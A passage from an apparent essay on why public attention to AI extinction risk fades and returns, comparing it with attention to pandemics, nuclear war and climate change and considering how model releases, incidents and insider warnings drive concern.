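However, a list of past predictions of extinction can only contain failures, since nobody would be left to record a success. Palladium accepts that each prediction must be judged separately. These examples also suggest that habituation doesn't last, because alarm returned with each new danger, and alarm about nuclear war returned several times.

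The essay has a better argument against the idea that progress renews attention. From about the 1860s, trains, mass production and electric light rapidly changed life in cities, and people talked a great deal about technological progress, but there was no popular fear that technology would destroy civilisation. People can evidently watch a technology improve for decades without becoming alarmed. However, they had little reason to expect electric light to cause extinction, whereas some of the people building AI have said openly that it could kill everyone.

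People seem to have become more used to new AI models than to the danger. A chatbot that could write a decent essay was astonishing in 2022 and is now ordinary, so a new model has to offer more to attract the same attention. The lack of a peak after o1 fits this. Yet the record readership for Wikipedia's article on existential risk came more than three years after the extinction statement. The share of voters who saw a risk to humankind had hardly changed, so the September alarm probably made existing worries more urgent.

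### What renews attention to other hazards

Attention to pandemics returns with a new outbreak, and attention to nuclear war returns with a confrontation between governments. Events that have renewed attention to climate change include a film and a protest movement. Each of these hazards can grow for years with little notice. New warheads look like old ones and are kept out of sight, and carbon dioxide is invisible. Much of the progress in AI between 2024 and early 2026 was also hard for most people to see.

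AI's dangers resemble each of these hazards in some way. The attack on Hugging Face was like a small outbreak, since it did little damage but showed what a worse attack might look like. Competition between the United States and China could lead to a confrontation like those of the Cold War. People who build AI have warned about it, just as some of the physicists who developed the atomic bomb later campaigned for its control.

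Unlike viruses, AI is something companies compete to improve, and that progress can itself trigger renewed attention. They are racing to build systems that can act on their own, which can cause more serious incidents unless safeguards improve as quickly. The race also has no agreed end point. Coverage of the Human Genome Project fell once that race was over, but AI developers start on the next model as soon as they finish the last.

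If progress in AI capabilities renews attention to risk, serious incidents and credible warnings should become more frequent as systems improve, and attention should return even without an election or a campaign. A long period of rapid progress with little concern about risk would count against this hypothesis, and 2025 came close to being such a period among officials.

Releases may also become a less important trigger for attention. Anthropic first gave Mythos to a limited group of organisations, and if developers keep restricting their most dangerous systems, ordinary people will see less of the progress that might alarm them. Attention would then depend more on incidents and on insiders willing to speak. But better security could prevent small incidents while the systems themselves became more dangerous. The public might then get no warning comparable to a small disease outbreak, which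 reminds governments to prepare for a large one.
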